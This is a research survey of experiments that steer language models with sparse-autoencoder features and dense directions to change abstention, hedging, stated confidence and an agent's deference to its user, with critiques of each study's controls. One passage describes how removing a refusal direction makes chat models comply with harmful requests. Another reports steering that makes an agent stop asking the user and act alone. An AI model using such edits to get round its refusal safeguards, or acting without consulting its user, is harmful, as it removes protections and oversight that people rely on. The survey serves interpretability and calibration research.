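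The comparison with the unsteered model is also somewhat uncertain, because an appendix gives a system prompt from the mining stage as the default for steered text runs but doesn't specify whether the unsteered runs used it too. With the abstention prompt, the steered and unsteered runs had the same instructions, and steering lowered the harmonic mean on mathematics from 74.2 to 65.7, because correct answers fell from 67.5 to 50.7 per cent. A model that a prompt has already made cautious may need less steering or none.

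Steering did not help on MuSiQue, whose questions require the model to combine several pieces of evidence. The harmonic mean fell from 61.1 to 59.9. Unsteered Qwen already abstained on 83.3 per cent of the unanswerable questions, and steering raised this only to 85.7 per cent. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that the model cannot identify a MuSiQue question as unanswerable until it has tried to connect the evidence, whereas the gate takes its measurement before the model writes anything. The uncertainty methods did not improve on the unsteered model either.

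### Other steering on "unknown" answers

A study of social bias also used SAE features and both kinds of question. In the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), an ambiguous question gives too little information to choose a person, so the right answer is "unknown". A disambiguated question includes context that settles the answer, so "unknown" is wrong.

In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) look for features whose activation during generation correlates with correct answers. They take the best feature from each layer and add its decoder direction, multiplied by the feature's average activation on correct answers. In their best version for Gemma 2 2B, they also discard features that do not help on validation questions.

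That version raised accuracy from 59.5 to 66.0 per cent on ambiguous questions and from 75.4 to 76.5 on disambiguated ones. But Cho and colleagues chose features separately for the two kinds of question, so a user would have to know which kind a question was before choosing the vector. Their transfer results, from the version without the discarding step, are a better test of selectivity. Features chosen on ambiguous questions raised accuracy from 59.1 to 62.1 per cent on ambiguous questions and from 75.4 to 76.1 on disambiguated ones. The gains are small, but one setting improved both, as selective abstention requires.

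However, these features may have little to do with recognising missing information. Features chosen on MMLU, the academic exam, raised accuracy on ambiguous questions even more, to 64.0 per cent, though they slightly lowered it on disambiguated ones. Steering may have made the model better at multiple-choice questions in general. Better formatting alone seems unlikely to explain the gain, because Cho and colleagues got 63.9 per cent on the ambiguous questions after removing all features for punctuation, code and similar structure.

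*Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) uses the same benchmark to test a steering direction that improved the bias score partly by making the model answer fewer questions. The direction had almost no selectivity. It switched the answer to "unknown" on 23.1 per cent of ambiguous questions, where this is right, and on 20.8 per cent of disambiguated ones, where it is wrong. On questions about religion, it switched about 80 per cent of both kinds, and accuracy on the disambiguated ones fell from 48.4 to 8.4 per cent.

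In *TRAPSBench* (2026), adding a direction at a single layer raised abstention on the control questions from 25 to 57 per cent in a Gemma model, from 16 to 50 in LLaVA and from 11 to 60 in a Qwen model. Subtracting the direction lowered abstention on the "void" questions in all three. The experiment did not test selectivity, because it added the direction on one set of questions and subtracted it on the other, so it does not show how a single fixed setting would affect both.

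A gate could make such a direction selective, but only if its features detect many kinds of unanswerable questions. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues tested this kind of detection in Gemma 2, without steering, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025). They chose features on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The best single features identified answerable questions with about 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the raw activations. Some features also worked on equations with an undefined variable but did badly on yes-or-no questions. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did no better than the best single feature on the other tests.

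Heindrich and colleagues found good features for the yes-or-no questions when they searched on that dataset directly, so the SAE had features that a search on SQuAD missed. A gate with features from one mining corpus could likewise stay closed on unanswerable questions that another feature in the same SAE would have detected.

Developers who can retrain a model can instead fine-tune it to abstain. *Knowing What Not to Answer* fine-tunes vision-language models on a mix of partly and fully answerable questions. The fine-tuned models became much better at withholding only the part they should not answer, and largely kept their performance on ordinary questions. Dr. No has the practical advantage of leaving the model's weights unchanged, but a choice between a single answer and "Unanswerable" can't show whether it could withhold only part of an answer.

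## Experiments on hedging, expressed confidence and deference

A model can state its doubt when it answers, or ask the user for help before it acts, instead of answering plainly or refusing. Either may serve the user better than "I don't know", since a hedged answer still gives them something to check.

There is little direct evidence that SAE features can produce such graded responses. Three arXiv searches found no study that added an SAE hedging feature and measured how much the model hedged. The searches covered directions for expressed uncertainty, steered SAE features for uncertainty or hedging, and steering of stated confidence. They did not cover web pages or forums, where such an experiment might also appear. The closest SAE studies look for features associated with doubt or suppress them, while the studies that raise and lower expressed doubt use dense directions rather than SAE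 features.

### SAE features associated with wrong answers

Ferrando and colleagues looked for features in chat models whose activation differs before right and wrong answers. They excluded questions the model declined to answer and recorded activations at a token just before the reply. They ranked features by a t-statistic, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, and chose the feature whose lowest score across kinds of entity was highest.

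The best feature in Gemma 2B, a first-generation Gemma model, separated right from wrong answers moderately well. Its activation correctly ranked a random pair of one right and one wrong answer about 73 per cent of the time. With a tuned threshold, it reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 72 per cent. If right and wrong answers were about equally common, that is only a small improvement on flagging every answer as wrong, which would score 67 per cent.

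In ordinary web text, this feature is active on phrases such as "remains under investigation" and "was not disclosed". These phrases concern information that nobody has released, so adding the feature might make the model write about undisclosed facts rather than express uncertainty about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues report no steering experiment with this feature.

A single feature may also capture too little of the model's uncertainty. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that some of the features associated with wrong answers in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, were for hedging language. But each feature explained less than 6 per cent of the variance in correctness, while linear probes explained over 35 per cent.

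Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, switched uncertainty features off rather than adding them. They measured uncertainty on MMLU as the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four options. In Llama 3.1 8B, 102 features were more active both when the model was uncertain and when it was wrong. The researchers suppressed 55 of these, after checking that suppressing each one alone lowered entropy without reducing accuracy. Average entropy fell from 0.824 to 0.205, and accuracy rose from 61.9 to 63.0 per cent. Suppressing random features changed almost nothing.

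This made the model badly overconfident, though Patel and colleagues present it as an improvement. With four options, entropy in natural units is at least 1.39 times the total probability of the options other than the model's first choice. Since average entropy was 0.205, those options received at most 15 per cent on average. The model therefore gave its chosen answers an average probability of at least 85 per cent, when only 63 per cent were right. Before the intervention, that average probability was at most about 76 per cent.

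The features were more useful for predicting whether Llama would answer correctly, which requires no steering. The researchers trained a classifier on three of them and let Llama answer only when the predicted chance of being right was at least 60 per cent. It answered 53 per cent of the questions, with 81 per cent accuracy. When Llama could choose "I don't know" as a fifth option instead, it answered 91 per cent, with 64 per cent accuracy. The entropy of the model's own output predicted correctness slightly better than the features did.

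### More hedging or better calibration

*Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024) measures hedging by counting words such as "possibly". This count would rise if steering added "possibly" to every answer, whether or not it was doubtful.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and readers think a plain answer is 90 per cent likely to be right and an answer with "possibly" is 30 per cent likely to be right. The calibration error here is the average gap between the likelihood readers infer from an answer's wording and how often answers with that wording are right.

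| Invented model | Hedged answers | Plain answers that are right | Hedged answers that are right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 0 | 60% | – | 30 points |
| Hedges at random | 50 | 60% | 60% | 30 points |
| Always hedges | 100 | – | 60% | 30 points |
| Hedges mostly when wrong | 50 | 90% | 30% | 0 points |

Going from no hedges to 100 changes nothing in this example. The second and fourth models hedge equally often, but only the fourth model's hedges help readers decide which answers to trust. Steering at a fixed strength applies the same change to every answer, so it can produce the fourth model's pattern only if the model's response to steering depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong.

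### A dense direction for expressed doubt

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a dense direction that changes how much doubt a model's wording expresses. They had a larger model score the doubt in each answer, then subtracted the average activations for the most assertive answers from those for the most doubtful ones. Adding the direction made Llama, Mistral and Qwen models sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction computed on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, also worked on two other datasets.

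To make the doubt selective, they chose a strength for each question:

α = semantic entropy − expressed doubt, limited to between 0 and a maximum

The disagreement in meaning among the model's sampled answers and the doubt expressed in its wording are measured on a common scale. The push toward more doubtful wording is strong when the answers disagree but the wording is confident, and there is no push when the wording is already doubtful enough. The push was applied only to answers that a detector had flagged as likely to be false.

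The table gives averages over the three question sets. The column for hedged wrong answers is the reported figure for all wrong answers minus the figure for confident wrong answers. Hedged wrong answers were rare before steering.

| Model | Confident wrong answers | Hedged wrong answers, after steering | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 3.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
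| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 6.3% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 8.5% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 3.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

Confident errors fell in every model, with little loss of correct answers. Ji and colleagues say they want nuanced expressions of uncertainty rather than abstention, but much of the improvement came from abstention. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell by about 10 points, of which hedged errors account for only 3.4. Most of the rest became refusals. Their scale of doubt runs from a plain answer through "I am not sure but" to "I don't know", so pushing a model along it can make the model refuse. In Qwen2.5 7B, more of the confident errors became hedged answers than refusals.

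Their control with random vectors also gives mixed results for Llama 3.1 8B. On NQ-Open, confident errors fell from 40.2 to 26.2 per cent with the uncertainty direction and to 35.2 per cent with random vectors. On TriviaQA, they fell from 23.3 to 19.0 per cent with the uncertainty direction and to 20.1 per cent with random vectors, so most of the reduction there didn't depend on the direction.

### Steering a stated percentage

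Researchers can avoid judging a model's wording by asking it to state its confidence as a number. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used dense directions to steer this stated confidence. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 45 per cent without steering. Adding the direction at three-quarters of the usual length of the activations raised the average to 86 per cent, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to 18 per cent.

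They also trained one linear probe to predict how often the model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. In Qwen2.5 7B, the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. This helps explain why a model can state high confidence on questions it usually gets wrong, and why steering it along the confidence direction may not improve calibration.

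Miao and Ungar therefore used the first probe to estimate the chance of a correct answer, then chose the steering strength that would make the model state that figure. Calibration error on the mathematics problems fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. This is the clearest evidence that steering can improve calibration, but the information about correctness comes from the probe. A developer could show users the probe's estimate directly, and the study does not compare steering with that option. The results also average 50 confidence statements per question, whereas a user would normally see one.

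A direction that changes a model's stated confidence may not affect hedging in its answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, steered Gemma 3 27B with dense directions after it had answered. Steering at the line break after the answer changed the confidence the model reported, while steering one token later had no effect. The answers were a few words long, and a check with another model found no hedging in them.

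A model's stated confidence may also reflect something other than its chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered and rated their confidence, then decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Their ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering Gemma 4 31B along a dense direction for stated confidence also shifted its later decisions about whether to abstain. Lowering a model's stated confidence may therefore make it withhold more answers without making it better at choosing which to withhold.

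### Asking the user for help

An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, can express doubt by asking the user a question. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tried to steer this behaviour in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. He wrote pairs of prompts meant to bring out or suppress five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. For each trait, he trained a linear probe on the SAE's feature activations and used its weights p_j to combine the decoder directions:

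v = p_1 d_1 + p_2 d_2 + … + p_F d_F

The vector combines multiple SAE features. In the autonomy vector, 48 features account for half of the squared length. Yap did not compare these vectors with dense directions, so the benefit of using an SAE is unknown.

He ran the agent 1,800 times, on 50 tasks under 36 conditions. Without steering, 78 per cent of its tool calls were questions to the user, although it made no tool calls in 38 per cent of runs. Adding twice the autonomy vector cut the average number of questions per run from 1.04 to 0.12 and raised the average number of other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10, as the agent searched the web and ran code. At five times the vector, it stopped calling tools.

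Steering strongly affects how often the agent asks, but it makes the agent ask less, which is the wrong direction for humility. Yap reports only positive multiples of the autonomy vector, so we don't know whether subtracting it would make the agent ask more. Adding the deference vector also made the agent ask less. Yap defined deference as following instructions literally and holding back challenges and suggestions, and an agent like that might well proceed without asking. The measures don't include whether a question was needed, so we can't tell whether steering removed useful or pointless questions.

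Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly move the agent along one axis, from deferring to the user to acting alone. The table shows effects at twice each vector, in standard deviations:

| Vector added | Runs without a question to the user | Other tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +0.94 | +1.00 |
| Tool use | +0.68 | +0.62 |
| Deference | +0.52 | +0.75 |
| Persistence | +1.29 | +0.25 |
| Risk calibration | +1.29 | +0.26 |

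With the first three vectors, the agent asked fewer questions and did more, which fits this account. The evidence is weaker for persistence and risk calibration. A run counts as autonomous if the agent asks the user no questions, even if it does nothing else, and neither vector significantly raised the number of other tool calls. Their large effects in the first column may largely come from runs in which the agent had stopped using tools. The five vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the shared axis is a pattern in behaviour rather than a single direction in the model.

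The risk-calibration vector shows that a good probe can yield a poor steering direction. Its probe and the tool-use probe used the same SAE, and each explained about 79 per cent of the variance in the labels on held-out prompts. Yet adding the risk-calibration vector only suppressed questions to the user and did not lead the agent to act instead. Yap infers that the direction is correlated with cautious or bold behaviour but does not cause it. The same could be true of Ferrando and colleagues' uncertainty feature, so its success at predicting errors is weak evidence of what adding it would do.

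Yap also tested adding the autonomy vector only while the model generates text, not while it processes the prompt. He found no significant effect and concluded that the model decides whether to ask or act before it starts writing. But with 50 runs per condition, the test could have missed a modest effect. Questions per run fell from 1.04 to 0.74 when he added the vector at twice its size, which could easily be chance. He tested this only for autonomy, and the result does not carry over to stated confidence, which Miao and Ungar changed most consistently by steering the tokens of the reply.

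## Comparisons with prompts, dense directions and other features

Yap steered an agent with combinations of SAE features but did not test whether a dense direction would have worked as well. Many experiments on abstention also omit this comparison. Training an SAE takes far more compute than writing a prompt or finding a dense direction, so its features have to provide a stronger effect, better selectivity or less damage to justify the extra compute.

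The standard dense method for refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted one average activation from the other:

r = (average h on harmful instructions) − (average h on harmless instructions)

Adding the direction r made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing the component along r from the residual stream made them comply with harmful ones. When He and colleagues steered Qwen3 models towards refusal, they used this work's procedure to choose a layer and its mixed set of prompts as one of their tests. On that set, their SAE feature raised Qwen3-4B's refusal rate from 76 to 93 per cent for unsafe prompts and from 0.8 to 28.5 per cent for safe ones. They report no result for r, so we cannot tell whether the SAE feature improved on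 this simpler method.

### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared twelve steering methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features, so every concept had a matching feature. For the methods that need training data, they also built 144 labelled examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept.

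The steered model had to work the concept into its replies to ten ordinary instructions. A language model scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that scores zero on any criterion gets zero overall. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method and concept, chose the one that scored best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five. For the prompting method, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept.

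| Steering score, out of 2 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and produce the concept) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
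| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAE features on average, and its lead was larger in the bigger model. The difference of means beat the SAE features by much less. It won 58.7 per cent of concept-by-concept comparisons, counting ties as half a win, and only 52.2 per cent at layer 31 of the 9B model.

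AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. Using the labelled examples to choose SAE features raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but made steering slightly worse. Linear probes were among the best detectors, at 0.940, but among the worst at steering. A feature that detects a concept well may therefore steer poorly. This matters for work on abstention, where researchers often choose a feature because it separates known from unknown names, or answerable from unanswerable questions.

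AxBench did not measure refusal or abstention, and its scoring would not suit either. Every reply is supposed to contain the concept, so a method isn't penalized for producing it indiscriminately. A refusal would presumably also score low on relevance to the instruction. The ranking might be different for refusal, since O'Brien and colleagues' system prompt raised refusal of unsafe Wild Guard prompts less than their stronger clamps did. AxBench is still a good reason to expect a well-written prompt to be a serious competitor.

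### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly due to the published descriptions of SAE features, which often concern single words rather than broader ideas. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blame the practice of choosing features by the text that activates them.

Their alternative starts with the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction favours most when projected onto the vocabulary. They then amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at whichever of these tokens the model now ranks highest:

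P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without it

A layer-8 feature for the word "primary" had an output score of almost zero. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an output score of 0.81 and, at a suitable strength, made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

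Arad and colleagues tested this filter on AxBench's concepts in Gemma 2 9B:

| Steering score, out of 2 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features without a filter, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
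| Prompt, reported by Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues claim a nearly threefold improvement over the scores in AxBench. Relative to their own rerun of the unfiltered features, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. About three-quarters of the total rise at layer 31 appeared before filtering. They suggest that this part may come from a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. They did not rerun the competing methods, whose scores might have risen too.

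The filtered averages also appear to cover only the features that passed. Dropping the concepts that are hardest to steer raises the average without making the others easier to steer. Someone who wants a model to abstain can't switch to an easier concept, so they can only look for a better abstention feature. Even with the filter, SAE features scored about half as high as prompting.

Arad and colleagues did not measure refusal or abstention either, and their score may not find the right features for these behaviors. Features in the middle layers tended to score low, and the unknown-entity feature that Ferrando and colleagues used in Gemma 2 2B comes from layer 15 of 26. That feature may work partly by reducing attention to a name. The neutral prompt contains no name, so the feature might not promote any particular word there and might be filtered out, even though it clearly changes refusals.

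Jørgensen and Hansen also responded to AxBench. They report that SAEs come close to LoRA's score on the benchmark when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features, though LoRA itself scored well below prompting. This supports the view that AxBench underestimated SAEs, but relying on labels removes one of the advantages of SAEs, since a developer with labelled examples could also compute a difference of means. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best choice for steering. An SAE can split one concept among several features, and the features most similar to a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well.

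### Interpretability and steering

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether features that people can understand are also useful for steering. They used 90 SAEs, 30 each for Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict which new passages would activate the feature. They measured steering with AxBench's procedure, using 100 concepts per SAE.

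They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, it is:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / all pairs

The association between an SAE's interpretability and its steering performance was about 0.298, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that the more interpretable SAE was better for steering in about 65 per cent of pairs. The association was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, and was −0.22 among those with 520. These two figures are imprecise because each group had only 15 SAEs.

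Wang and colleagues then proposed a different rule for choosing features. They amplify one feature and measure how much the model's confidence in its next token changes. With p as the probability of the most likely token, the version they found best is:

change in token confidence = −log(p after) + log(p before)

Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.5. If amplifying a feature lowers the top probability to 0.25, the change is +0.69, and if amplification raises it to 0.9, the change is −0.59. Features with large changes in either direction rank highly. The ranking does not depend on which token becomes more likely, so a feature that only disrupts the model's predictions could also rank highly. The researchers therefore test steering with groups of high-ranking features and keep the best group for each SAE.

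| Average steering score | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The abstract reports that the new rule improves on the output score by 52.52 per cent. On these figures, the improvements are 41, 37 and 13 per cent, an average of about 30 per cent. The published number seems to come from subtracting the output score's gain over the unselected features, 75.1 per cent, from the new rule's, 127.6 per cent. The new rule did better than the output score in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design, although the paper says it did better in all of them. With one design in Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.143, against 0.389 for the output score.

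After selection, the association between interpretability and steering performance fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues did not measure refusal or abstention, but if their result extends to abstention, an easily described "uncertainty" feature is no more likely to steer the model well than an obscure one.

### Constant and decaying steering

A poor result may also come from how long the steering lasts. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), Xie found that adding an SAE direction at full strength to every generated token could make Gemma 2 write "Since Since Since" instead of solving a mathematics problem. Xie's remedy was to reduce the strength as the reply goes on:

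α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

Here t is the number of tokens generated so far, and ω and k set the rate of decay. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the coefficient falls from 400 at the start to 50 after two tokens and about 3 after eight. Setting k = 0 gives constant steering.

Xie compared steering with one SAE feature in this way to steering with the mean difference in activations between prompts with and without worked examples. Both tended to make the model start its response with a particular word, so Xie also tried adding that word to the prompt without steering.

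| Accuracy | Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | Gemma 2 2B, SVAMP | Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | Gemma 2 9B, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 39.6% | 22.3% | 64.7% |
| Mean difference | 12.1% | 40.3% | 53.4% | 54.5% |
| Corresponding word ("If" or "First") | 15.1% | 38.9% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| SAE feature, decaying | 16.8% | 42.2% | 49.1% | 68.6% |
| Corresponding word ("Since" or "to") | 16.4% | 42.7% | 48.7% | 67.5% |
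| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.2% | 48.3% | 69.6% | 80.6% |

Steering with the SAE feature beat steering with the mean difference in three of the four columns. In every column, however, it scored within about a point of adding a single word, and worked examples in the prompt did much better than either kind of steering.

In Xie's tests of constant steering on formatting instructions, the better method depended on the behaviour. The mean difference produced valid JSON, a structured data format, in 97.6 per cent of cases, compared with 43.9 per cent for the best SAE feature. For replies in capital letters, the SAE feature succeeded in 81.6 per cent of cases and the mean difference in 65.5 per cent.

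The study did not test refusal or abstention. Decaying the steering might suit abstention, because a model often commits to declining in its first few words, and the steering would then disturb the rest of the reply less. But the model might begin with an apology and then answer anyway. And if steering mostly supplies an opening word, starting the reply with "Unfortunately" could have the same effect.

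### Choosing features by outcome or by distribution

Cho and colleagues' CorrSteer selects features by their correlation with correct answers. Unlike the four studies just described, it measured a form of knowledge abstention, since "unknown" was the right answer to the ambiguous questions in its bias test.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, instead compares how often each feature is active in two collections of text. If feature j is active with probability p in one collection and q in the other, the difference between the two is measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

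D_j = H((p + q)/2) − H(p)/2 − H(q)/2

H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, which is 1 bit at a probability of one half and 0 at certainty. A feature with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 contributes about 0.53 bits, and one with p = q contributes nothing. The method adds features one at a time, choosing the one expected to bring the model's overall pattern of activity closest to the target collection. It accounts for how adding one decoder direction changes the activity of other features, and it rejects features that would move the model too far from general text.

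The main test measured whether steering could make the model ask a particular type of question about a topic, such as one about causes, evidence or alternatives, which has little to do with abstention. In Gemma 2 9B, steering at layer 31 produced the intended type 95 per cent of the time on average over seven types, compared with 82 per cent for a prompt. Most of that lead came from questions about scope, where the prompt worked only 25.5 per cent of the time. Without them, the averages are 95 per cent for steering and 91 per cent for the prompt.

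Morise reports the best result for each type from up to 34 combinations of strength and budget, whereas a prompt has no strength to vary. Luck tends to inflate the best of many scores. If all 34 settings had a true success rate of 90 per cent and Morise tested each on a separate set of 200 topics, the best would score about 94 per cent by chance. Rewriting the prompt a few times might also have fixed the failure on scope.

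In a second experiment, closer to safety refusal, Morise built a vector from harmful and harmless replies to harmful requests, then used it to steer Llama 3.1 8B on jailbreak prompts. The replies' average harmlessness rating, given by a language model, rose from 4.47 to 4.86 out of 5. A safe, helpful answer and a refusal could score equally well, so the ratings don't show how often the model refused. Of the ten most influential features, only four responded to dangerous content or to phrases such as "I cannot provide a". A search for refusal features might have missed the other six, which responded to phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing".

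### Controls for a claim about abstention

To show that an SAE feature makes a model abstain reliably, researchers should compare it with a tuned prompt. They should write several versions of the prompt and choose among them using validation questions that include answerable ones. A single wording is a poor test because the same prompt made LLaVA abstain on nearly everything in UNK-VQA but beat steering on parts of MM-UPD. Xie's results suggest including a fixed opening word among the candidates.

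The study also needs a dense direction computed from the same labelled examples used to find the SAE feature. It should be applied at the same layer and token positions, with a gate if the SAE vector has one. These details can change which method scores higher when the margin is as small as Dr. No's half-point lead over dense steering.

Random features used as controls should add a vector of the same length to the residual stream as the chosen feature. Equal coefficients do not guarantee this. AxBench, for example, multiplies the coefficient by each feature's maximum activation. Studies should test several random features rather than one. They should record correct answers as well as refusals, because Qwen3-4B refused almost nothing under random steering. The same control applies when researchers remove features instead of adding them, as in the Qwen3.6-27B experiment in the next section.

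Prompts and dense directions should each be tested at their own best setting. A strength that suits one feature may do nothing for another. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of features that did not respond at any tested strength ranged from 2.7 per cent at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model to 46 per cent at layer 36. Every method should get a similar number of tuning attempts on the same validation questions, and the chosen settings should then be tested once on new questions.

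The fairest comparison would set the same limit on how many correct answers each method may lose, then measure which method abstains correctly most often. Hasanov and colleagues came closest to this design, though they used only one wording of the abstention prompt.

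## Replications and tests of whether the model uses the feature

A feature can outperform random controls and still have little effect on the model's ordinary decisions to abstain. Two follow-ups to Ferrando and colleagues are relevant here. One looks for entity features in a model more than ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. The other measures how much of Gemma 2 2B's abstention the original features account for at their ordinary values.

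### A replication in a 27-billion-parameter model

In the 2026 workshop paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino searched for entity features in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model. As in Gemma, the signal was strongest in the middle layers. The best feature, at layer 31, had an AUROC of 0.814, so its activation correctly ranked a random pair of one known and one unknown name about 81 per cent of the time. A linear probe on the raw activations reached 0.887, and a difference of means 0.859. The confidence intervals for the feature (0.731 to 0.898) and the probe (0.823 to 0.941) overlap, so the probe may not be better, but the SAE showed no advantage in detection.

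Steering with this feature alone had no effect on refusal calibration, which is how well the model's refusals match what it doesn't know. Vicentino then removed 200 features at once, 0.3 per cent of the dictionary. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations from that of removing random sets of the same size, which would normally be strong evidence that the chosen features matter for the behaviour.

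Removing the features had an effect, but not a useful one, because the model invented more answers about known entities. When Vicentino had Claude grade the replies, wrong answers had risen from 62 to 77 per cent and correct ones had fallen from 8 per cent to zero. The remaining replies, presumably mostly refusals, fell from 30 to 23 per cent. A comparison with random sets could not show this, because it measures only whether a change is unusually large.

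The baseline is odd, because a model that answers only 8 per cent of questions correctly hardly "knows" the entities. The labels may be poor, the questions may have been harder than the ones used for labelling, or the judge may have been too strict. The sample also seems small, since 50 names of each kind would give an AUROC interval about that wide. If the correctness check used a similar number, 8 per cent is about four answers. The study has a single author and used a single language model as judge, so its figures need independent confirmation before anyone relies on their size.

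### Four claims about a feature

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, audited the two Gemma 2 2B features from the original entity experiment. They separate four claims that researchers often run together:

| Claim | Meaning for the unknown-entity feature | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Association | It is more active on unknown names | Repeat the comparison on new names |
| Control | Changing it changes how often the model abstains | Steer, and compare the value reached with the natural range |
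| Sufficiency | Its ordinary values are enough to produce abstention | Installation |
| Use | The model's own abstention depends on it | Removal or downstream rescue |

Steering establishes only control. The tests for sufficiency and use instead give the feature values that it takes on real questions. Che and Li pair a question about a known entity with a similar question about an unknown one. Let B be the abstention rate. The natural contrast is the difference that the feature is supposed to explain:

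Δ = B(unknown) − B(known)

Installation copies the feature's value from the unknown entity's question into the known entity's question, and removal copies it the other way:

installation = [B(known, with the unknown entity's value) − B(known)] / Δ

removal = [B(unknown) − B(unknown, with the known entity's value)] / Δ

A result of 1 means that the feature accounts for the whole contrast, and 0 means that it accounts for none of it.

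Downstream rescue starts by editing an earlier layer in a way that changes the feature and makes the model abstain less often on unknown entities. The researchers leave that edit in place, restore the feature to its original value at a later layer, and measure how much abstention returns:

rescue = [B(edited, feature restored) − B(edited)] / [B(unknown) − B(edited)]

The feature's "sufficiency strength" is its installation result. Its "use strength" is the larger of its removal and rescue results, because either test can miss a feature the model uses. For example, if two components carry the same information, removing one changes nothing.

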